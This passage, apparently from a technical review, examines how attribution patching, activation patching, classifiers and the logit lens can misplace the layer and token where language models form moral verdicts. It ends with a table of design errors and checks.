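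In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26% compared with spending the same time only on the largest estimates. In Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the reduction was 11 to 24%. However, the errors were already small before correction. In a subset of the Gemma prompts, they added up to between 1.4 and 1.8% of the total effect, and both ways of allocating the patches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons.

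The random draw was essential because the errors of components with large estimates are a poor guide to the errors of the others. When the researchers instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates and applied it to the rest, the average error rose in eight of nine combinations of model and task. It nearly doubled on Gemma's name task.

Second-order corrections are slow in practice. On the name task in Gemma-2-9B, correcting 256 neurons in five steps took 169 seconds per layer, while patching all 14,336 neurons exactly took 125 seconds. In another test, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact patches, partly because the researchers ran the exact patches in batches of 16.

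For analyses of many prompts, Zhang and colleagues measure each component's average error on 50 prompts and add it to the component's average estimate on new prompts. This cut the error of the average effects by 75 to 79% on factual completion. On the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%, probably because the exact patches were run on prompts with large estimates, which were not typical. Where the correction helped, it was projected to be worth the extra computation only after 500 to 2,700 prompts. With 100 prompts, checking the largest estimates was always better.

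### What follows for moral pairs

These error measurements come from prompts about names, facts, years, grammar and code. Applying them to moral pairs is an extrapolation, although some of the quantities involved are known for moral prompts.

Swapping a content word probably makes the patch large in the early layers. Before the first layer, *d* at the edited token is the whole difference between two embeddings, such as those of "Comforting" and "Mocking". If these vectors are equally long and orthogonal, *d* is about 1.4 times as long as either of them. At every other token, *d* is zero until attention heads move the difference there. Zhang and Wang also found that the curvature changed fastest in the first layer of GPT-2, though Gemma-2-2B showed no such pattern. Early-layer estimates for the edited verb therefore deserve the most doubt. Edits such as "before" to "after" may produce shorter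 patches, which a researcher can check by measuring the length of *d*.

Gaussian noise makes the patch even longer. At the usual three standard deviations, *d* is about 2.1 times as long as the difference between two unrelated words. If the score curves equally in both directions, the leading error is then about 4.5 times as large, while the estimate roughly doubles. These figures are calculated, since none of the experiments above used Gaussian noise. The test closest to a moral minimal pair used 49 factual prompts with one landmark swapped for another. In that test, the second-order term cut the average error by 54% in GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia-410M.

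A confident verdict is a problem for any score based on probability. The fictional dilemmas of *Decoded but Unused* provide real values. The average difference between the logits for Yes and No was −12 after the condemning tellings and +0.10 after the sympathetic ones. Suppose a patch moves the model all the way from one average to the other, and the score is the probability of Yes out of Yes and No:

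| Direction of the patch | True effect on the probability | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic into condemning | +0.525 | +0.00007 |
| Condemning into sympathetic | −0.525 | −3.02 |

The first estimate is about 7,000 times too small. The second is nearly six times too large and gives a fall of 3, which is impossible because a probability can fall by at most 1. If the score is the logit difference, this last step adds no error in either direction. Measurements show that answer words can have very low probabilities on moral prompts, as with "Acceptable" in *Rule vs. Consequence*, but the amount of error this adds to attribution patching has only been inferred.

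For the same reason, comparisons between kinds of pair can be misleading. If the edited words are further apart in moral pairs than in etiquette pairs, *d* is longer and the relative error is larger. A head with a strongly curved effect could then seem to account for a different share of the total on moral pairs, even if its true share were the same. Averaging over more pairs would not remove this difference, because errors in the same direction do not cancel out.

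Two corners of the layer-by-token map can be used to check the gradient estimates without any patching. Recovery is always 1 at the edited tokens before the first layer and at the final position after the last, so the true effect at each corner equals the gap, which the researcher already knows from the two ordinary runs. The difference between the gap and the gradient estimate at each corner is therefore the estimate's error. Only the final normalisation and the scoring formula come after the second corner, so a large error there suggests changing the score. A large error at the first corner alone suggests that the problem is in the rest of the network.

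### A checking routine

For pairs as short as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally", a researcher can often patch every head and every cell of the map exactly and do without estimates. Liga and colleagues did this for the heads of all 14 of their models. With long stories, or when the components are single neurons, the following routine keeps most of the speed of attribution patching:

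1. **Screen by gradient.** Use a logit difference or log-odds as the score, estimate every component's effect, and check the two corners of the map.
2. **Flag by reliability score.** Calculate the score on a few pairs, since a component's errors tend to recur, and flag values above about 0.3. Flag every component whose estimate is zero or close to it but whose *d* is not.
3. **Patch exactly.** Run the flagged components, the components with the largest estimates, and a random sample of those with small estimates and low reliability scores.
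4. **Compare the two directions.** Repeat the screen and the exact patches with the source and receiving runs exchanged.

The second step requires scoring many components together without mixing in their interactions. Zhang and colleagues multiply each component's patch by +1 or −1 at random and average over several draws, so that the interactions cancel on average. But with all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B and eight draws, the noise for a typical head on one prompt would be about 27 times as large as the curvature being measured. Scores from so few draws can suggest which heads to patch exactly, but they shouldn't be used to correct the estimates.

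In a model with 1,024 heads, patching 100 flagged or high-scoring heads and a random sample of 64 others would take 164 runs per pair in each direction, or 13,120 runs for 80 pairs instead of 81,920. The random sample shows whether small estimates are generally too low, but it can easily miss a rare exception. If none of the 64 heads has a large effect, up to 5% of the remaining 924, or more than 40 heads, could still have one (at 95% confidence). Kramár and colleagues search for such exceptions by patching many random subsets of the low scorers and comparing the average effect of the subsets that contain a given component with that of the subsets that don't. This works if the components' effects are roughly additive.

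The last step is to compare estimates with exact effects separately in each direction. If a head's exact effects have the same size in both directions but its estimates differ, curvature is the likely cause. If the exact effects differ too, the head's influence depends on the rest of the prompt, as with the two kindness signals, and a better estimate would not remove the difference. Estimates that match in size can still both be wrong. In the logistic example, patching from −4 to 4 and from 4 to −4 gives estimates of +0.141 and −0.141, which are both almost seven times too small.

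## How design choices misplace the layer and token where a verdict forms

Exact patches avoid the errors of gradient estimates, but they can still put a verdict in the wrong layer. Part of the problem is that researchers use the phrase "where the verdict forms" for several different things. In the invented 24-layer model of the opening section, which reads "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally", these point to different layers and tokens:

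| Meaning of "where" | How to find it | Answer in the invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model keeps the edited word | Last layer at which patching the edited tokens recovers half of the gap | "Mocking", layer 6 |
| Where information about it reaches the final position | First layer at which patching the final position recovers a tenth of the gap | "morally", layer 9 |
| Where a classifier can first decode it | First layer at which a classifier tells the two versions apart | "Mocking", layer 1; "morally", layer 7 |
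| Where patching first recovers half of the gap | The same patch at the final position, with a higher threshold | "morally", layer 16 |
| Where it becomes readable as an answer word | First layer whose vector, converted directly into word scores, favours the model's final answer | "morally", layer 20 |

The answers in the three patching rows come from the layer-by-token map, with layer 9 interpolated. The answers in the classifier and answer-word rows were invented separately, because a patching map contains no information about either.

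The answers differ because the measures require different things of a vector. A classifier needs only a consistent difference between acceptable and unacceptable versions, whether or not the model uses it. Patching works only if the later layers respond to the difference. Reading the vector as an answer word also requires the difference to lie in the direction that the model's output stage converts into words like "wrong".

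The layer reported also depends on the recovery threshold. In the same map, patching the final position recovers 10% of the gap at layer 9, 50% at layer 16 and 90% at about layer 22. The 50% threshold is a convention, and nothing special needs to happen in the model at the layer where recovery reaches it.

None of the five measures directly finds the layer where the model combines the scenario's words into a verdict. The crossed set, which pairs "helping" or "hindering" with "the rescuers" or "the kidnappers", can narrow this down because neither word alone predicts the verdict. A linear classifier therefore can't read the verdict from a vector that only encodes the two words separately. The first layer where the classifier succeeds is a reasonable estimate of where the model has combined them. Patching would still be needed to show that the model uses the result.

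### The first MLP block

The first MLP block is the clearest case of a misplaced verdict. In an early search on their original pairs, Liga and colleagues found that this block had the largest effect of any component. If they had tested only moral pairs, they could have reported that moral judgments form in the first layer.

They then ran the same patch on other kinds of pair, in a replication on Llama-3.2-1B:

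| Kind of pair | Mean absolute effect of the first MLP block | Compared with the next-strongest MLP block |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.316 | 1.8 times |
| Other norms | 0.300 | 1.9 times |
| Neutral (weather, buildings and so on) | 0.202 | 2.7 times |

The block's effect is nearly as strong for bad manners as for cruelty, and its lead over the other MLP blocks is largest on the neutral pairs. Its absolute effect is smaller on those pairs, probably because the gap is smaller. The gap averaged 0.39 on the moral pairs and 0.25 on the neutral controls, and the effect is about 80% of the gap in both cases.

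This fits the explanation that the block carries the identity of the edited word. Every later layer receives the block's output, so copying that output from the "Comforting" run gives those layers most of the information that identifies the word as "Comforting". The same would happen if the model were making a non-moral judgment, such as one about the weather.

The block's recovery was also high for every kind of new pair. The tokens in these pairs align, so misalignment in the original set can't explain the result. The experiment correctly shows that the verdict depends on this block, but any answer that depends on the edited word would also depend on the block.

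### How one word moves the halfway point

The halfway point at the final position has a median of 0.67 of the depth with "morally" in the prompt and 0.53 without it. It varies widely between models, from 0.48 to 0.80 with the word and from 0.39 to 0.63 without it. A claim such as "moral verdicts form two thirds of the way through the network" would therefore be wrong for several of the models even with the prompt held fixed.

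The halfway layer hardly differed between moral pairs and pairs about other norms. With "morally", it was the same for both in 7 of the 14 models and within one layer in 6 of the other 7. Without that word, it was the same in 11 models. Liga and colleagues take this as support for a shared pathway, but they note that a separate moral computation could still run in the same layers.

The study doesn't establish why "morally" delays the halfway point. Information about the phrase may collect at "is" first and then take a further step to "morally". This is compatible with the attention of the ten selected heads, which at the final position put a median of 28% of their attention on "is morally", compared with 15% for the average head. But that figure includes attention to "morally" itself, so it doesn't show a relay through "is". A researcher could test for a relay by patching "is" alone, layer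 by layer, in the prompt that ends in "morally". If there is one, this patch should recover a large part of the gap at slightly earlier layers than patching the final position does.

The scoring formula can also move the halfway point. Suppose the log-odds of approval are −1.5 in the receiving run and +4 in the source run. The probability of approval, counting only approving and condemning words, then rises from 0.18 to 0.98. The model reaches the midpoint, 0.58, after a third of the change in log-odds. If the recoveries in the opening map were in log-odds, the halfway layer would be 16 by log-odds but about 14 by probability. Patching in the opposite direction would require two thirds of the change in log-odds to reach the same midpoint, so the halfway layer would be about 19. With probability as the score, reversing the patch could therefore move the halfway layer by about five layers,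 even if the log-odds profile were identical in both directions.

The edited tokens carried half of the gap until about 25% of the model's depth for pairs about conduct, but until 41% to 47% for descriptive pairs such as the one about the harvest. The later figure may reflect the position of the edit, which the researchers did not match between the descriptive pairs and the others, rather than models processing facts about things later than conduct. "Steady rain" and "severe drought" come at the end of the phrase, so there are few later tokens to which the difference can spread.

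Settling on one token is no easier than settling on one layer. The researchers used gradients to estimate where the signals entering the ten heads come from. The median share was 30 to 40% for the edited tokens, 23 to 28% for later words of the phrase and 21 to 30% for the cue. These estimates were rough in some models, but they don't support the idea that the model forms its verdict at a single word.

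### A dip in the late layers

The logit lens is another way to look for the verdict. It applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to a vector from an earlier layer, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. When plotted against depth, the resulting verdict score should approach the final answer.

In the models of Liga and colleagues, the curve for acceptable versions often moves towards condemnation in late layers and then recovers before the output. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average dip on the original moral pairs was 0.43, which is larger than the average gap of 0.39. One could easily read this dip as a late moral reconsideration.

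On the new prompts with "morally", the dip was about as large for other norms (0.22 of the gap) as for moral pairs (0.25), and small for descriptive pairs (0.07). Without "morally", it nearly vanished in three small Llama models. It remained in most of the larger models, where it was two to four times as large on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it was 0.38 of the gap on moral pairs and 0.20 on the others. Adjusting for word valence showed that the unpleasant words in the acceptable moral phrases explain about half of this difference.

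The logit lens may be misleading, because it treats a vector from the middle of the model as if it were already in the format the output stage uses. The researchers therefore repeated the test on the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, using the Jacobian lens, which accounts for how the remaining layers transform the vector on average. The dip remained, but with "morally" it was now as large for descriptive pairs as for moral ones, so the choice of lens also affects which kinds of pair appear to have a dip.

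Comparing both versions of each pair accounts for most of the apparent reversal. With the cue, the difference between the two scores dipped by at most a third as much as the score of the acceptable version. Some invented values show what this looks like:

| Layer | Acceptable version | Unacceptable version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | +0.4 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| 21 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 24 | +0.4 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

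The acceptable version's score falls by 0.4, but most of this drop comes from a general shift towards condemning words that affects both versions. The model's verdict on one act relative to the other changes only slightly.

Liga and colleagues draw no conclusions from the dip and do not settle what causes it. They describe it as a late shift that depends on the evaluative wording and is somewhat larger for moral content. Word valence alone doesn't seem to explain it. The dip is lowest at 0.8 to 0.95 of the model's depth, after information about the edited word has reached the final position.

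### One set of dilemmas, several layers

The pairs in *Decoded but Unused* show how far apart different measures can be on the same prompts. The researchers compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 33, on their hundred fictional events. They took all measurements at the final position.

| Measurement | Instruction-tuned | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
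| Classifier that tells sympathetic from condemning tellings | At least 85% correct at every layer; best at layer 14 (97%) | At least 85% correct at every layer; best at layer 25 (92%) |
| Alignment of the framing difference with the "Yes" minus "No" direction (cosine) | Below 0.05 up to layer 22; peak of 0.31 at layer 25 | Never above about 0.05 |
| Difference between the tellings through the logit lens | Near zero for about 20 layers; large at the output | Flat; 0.04 at the output |
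| Recovery from patching the vector that enters layer 20 | 0.521 or 0.885, depending on direction | Almost no difference to recover |

The classifier therefore locates the tuned model's framing at every layer, while the alignment locates it at layer 25. Patching the vector entering layer 20 already recovers more than half of the difference in either direction, so the model must have brought enough information to the final position by then, although the alignment was still close to zero. The paper gives no patching results for earlier layers, so the first layer at which recovery passes half is unknown.

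The researchers conclude that instruction tuning changed how the model uses information about the framing, not whether it has that information. The comparison supports this well, since the pretrained model distinguishes the tellings without giving different answers. But it doesn't show that the pretrained model already contains a moral verdict, because the classifier learned to recognise the telling, and the tellings also differ in wording and narrator. For one event, the man who unleashes a devastating weapon narrates the sympathetic version, and a refugee boy in its path narrates the condemning one. A classifier could separate many such texts by their vocabulary. Training another classifier on word counts alone would show how much of the accuracy vocabulary can explain.

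Another experiment supports a gradual change of format between layers 20 and 28. The researchers removed certain directions from the tuned model's vectors and measured how much of the 12.18-logit shift between the tellings disappeared. They removed either the "Yes" minus "No" direction or the four main directions in which the two tellings differ:

| Layer | "Yes" minus "No" direction | Four framing directions | The four, made independent of "Yes" minus "No" | Largest effect of random directions |
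|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| 25 | 65% | 99% | 82% | 5% |
| 28 | 81% | 94% | 52% | 29% |

At layer 20, the shift depends mostly on information that the output stage can't yet decode as "Yes" or "No". By layer 28, the answer direction carries much more of the shift, but removing the part independent of that direction still eliminates about half of it. The framing has therefore only partly fused with the answer by then, although the paper describes it as fused.

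The random directions are a fairly weak control. Four random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions contain very little of the difference between the tellings, whereas the researchers chose the framing directions because they contain most of it. Deriving the framing directions from half of the events and testing them on the rest would be more convincing.

The same paper locates a "writer circuit" of ten attention heads, with the strongest at layers 23 and 24. Replacing their outputs with averages reduced the shift by 59%, while doing the same to random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. The location of the ten heads partly follows from how the researchers chose them. They ranked the heads of layers 10 to 25 by how strongly each wrote in the "Yes" minus "No" direction. A head that gathered the relevant facts at layer 12 and passed them on in another format would score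 low, even if the verdict depended heavily on it.

The ten heads that Liga and colleagues selected by patching are of that kind. Patching or removing them affects the answer, but their median direct contribution is only 2.2% of the logit difference with "morally". Most of their influence passes through later components. Typically, only one of the ten heads with the largest direct contributions was also selected by patching. A search for heads that contribute directly to the answer can therefore produce a list that barely overlaps with a list of heads the answer depends on.

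### Layer claims without a matching patch

Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, make a claim about layers without using patching. They trained a transformer with two layers and two attention heads per layer on choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. Its input is the number of characters of each of 23 kinds in each of two outcomes, rather than text. It predicts which outcome people prefer with 77% accuracy.

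The paper concludes that bias against criminals forms in the first layer and the preference for humans over animals in the second. The researchers compared scenarios that differ in these respects, but copied nothing between them. For each head they calculated

importance = variance of its attention weights × |correlation of those weights with the model's bias|

For legality, importance summed over the heads was 0.013 in the first layer and negligible in the second. For species, most of the importance was in the second layer, where the sum was 0.013.

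This measure can't establish which head causes the bias. A head may attend strongly to a criminal but write nothing that affects the model's choice. Its attention could still correlate with the choice, because both change when a criminal is present. The number of character types may also affect how much any one attention weight varies, since "criminal" is a single type and the contrast between humans and animals involves many.

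Goel and colleagues removed 45 of the 256 neurons in the second layer's MLP block, choosing ones that tracked the model's overall weighting of the characters. Agreement with that weighting fell from 92.1% to 90.8%, while removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect. This is evidence that the chosen neurons contribute slightly to the overall score, but it doesn't support separate locations for legality and species bias, which the intervention didn't test.

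The missing patching test would be unusually easy to run because every input has the same 46 character slots, so any two scenarios align, and there are only four heads to patch. Researchers could swap each head's output between a scenario with a criminal and one with a law-abiding person, then do the same for a human and an animal. Until someone does this, the paper's proposal to reduce bias against criminals by fixing one head's attention rests on a correlation.

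Raimondi and colleagues patched between two models instead of between two scenarios. They copied the pretrained model's residual stream into the fine-tuned model, which creates a hybrid that is the pretrained model up to the patched layer and the fine-tuned model after it. If patching at layer 18 removes the fine-tuned model's bias, then something fine-tuning changed in layers 1 to 18 was necessary for the bias, but the important change could have been at layer 5.

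To credit layer 18 itself, one would need to show that the patch works there and fails at layer 17. It would also help to swap only what layer 18 adds, or to build the opposite hybrid and see whether the bias appears.

The size of the reported effect raises another problem. At the best layer for each model, the patch reduced the difference in intentionality ratings between bad and good side effects as follows:

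| Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Best patched layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

The hybrids show less bias than either model they come from. This may be partly because the researchers tried every layer and reported the lowest value. A hybrid that gave every scenario the same rating would also show no difference between good and bad side effects, and the paper doesn't report the two ratings separately after patching. Those ratings, on scenarios not used to choose the layer, would show whether the hybrid still responds to the story.

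The researchers did check that the patched models could still answer questions from four standard benchmarks. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points on average. For Mistral, however, the average hides large changes in opposite directions:

| Benchmark | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.5% | 53.4% | 59.3% |
| HellaSwag | 61.3% | 56.3% | 59.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 42.6% | 55.9% | 46.1% |

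On all three, the patched model moved at least 65% of the way back towards the pretrained one. The patch apparently undid much of Mistral's fine-tuning, including the moral bias. The study gives good evidence that fine-tuning introduced the bias, but its claim that a particular layer encodes the bias needs a control, such as testing the same patch on ratings unrelated to side effects.

### Redundant components and effects that don't add up

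All the maps so far come from changing one place at a time, which can miss a component whose work another component duplicates. Suppose either of the two kindness signals from the opening section is enough for approval, so the verdict score is 1 if at least one head gives the signal and 0 otherwise.

| Direction of the patch | Head A alone | Head B alone | Sum of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
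| "Comforting" into "Mocking" | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| "Mocking" into "Comforting" | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In one patching direction, the effects of replacing each head alone add up to twice the change from replacing both. In the other, both heads look irrelevant when replaced separately, although replacing them together reverses the verdict. Adding more scenario pairs would give the same result. Removing heads one at a time has the same weakness, and later components may also partly compensate for the missing head.

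In practice, the effects of single heads do not add up to the gap. On the original moral pairs in Llama-3.2-1B, the absolute effects of all 512 heads summed to an average of 3.5, nine times the average gap. Some of these effects have opposite signs and cancel, and the misaligned pairs may have inflated others. For either reason, a head's share of this total does not measure how much of the verdict it produces.

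The layer 20 patches in *Decoded but Unused* show how layer order contributes to this. Copying the layer's attention and MLP outputs separately from the condemning run gave recoveries that add up to 0.358. Copying the whole vector recovered 0.885 before the layer and 0.918 after it, so the layer seems to add only 0.033. But when the vector is patched before layer 20, the layer's attention and MLP compute from the patched vector and produce much of their contribution anyway. The 0.358 measures their separate effects without the earlier changes, and the 0.033 measures what copying their outputs adds once those changes are in place.

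The effects of removing heads do sometimes add up. In the same model, removing the ten writer heads lowered the shift by 7.14 logits, and removing ten heads that work against them raised it by 2.47. Removing both groups lowered it by 4.67, exactly the difference. The ten heads reported by Liga and colleagues also show no dramatic redundancy. Removing the top head eliminated about 2% of the gap, removing the first five about 10%, and removing all ten 23%. If the other nine had fully compensated for the top head, removing it would have had no effect. Heads outside the group could still duplicate these ten.

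Testing every combination is impractical, since 512 heads already form 130,816 pairs. A researcher can instead patch all the heads in a layer together, or add heads to a group one at a time and watch for a sudden jump in recovery. In the middle layers, the difference may also be spread over several words, so it makes sense to patch all the words between the edited tokens and the final position as one block before concluding that none of them matters.

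### Errors of location and how to detect them

| Design choice | Resulting error | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The two versions differ in length | The layer profile follows the token count | Copy every position; recovery should be 1 at any layer |
| The study has only moral pairs | The place where the model registers the edited word passes for the place of the verdict | Run the same patch on etiquette and neutral pairs |
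| The study compares raw effects between kinds of pair | Almost every head looks moral | Compare shares, with the same frame and answer words |
| All prompts end in "morally" | The verdict seems to arrive later than it does without the word | Repeat with other endings |
| The patch runs in one direction, with a probability as the score | The halfway layer shifts with the starting point | Reverse the patch and repeat it with log-odds |
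| The patch copies the whole residual stream | One layer gets credit for the work of earlier ones | Compare adjacent layers and patch the layer's own output |
| The only evidence is a classifier | The location is too early, or the model doesn't use the information | Patch or remove what the classifier reads |
| The logit lens covers only one version | A general shift in the score looks like a change of verdict | Subtract the two versions and try another lens |
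| The only evidence is attention weights | A head that attends to a word appears to cause the verdict | Patch the head and compare it with random heads |
| The study reports the best layer of a sweep | Chance or a damaged model looks like a precise location | Test that layer on new scenarios and report both scores |
| All estimates come from gradients | Important components can have estimates near zero | Patch a random sample of low scorers exactly |
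| Every patch changes one component | Redundant components look irrelevant | Patch groups of heads and blocks of tokens |
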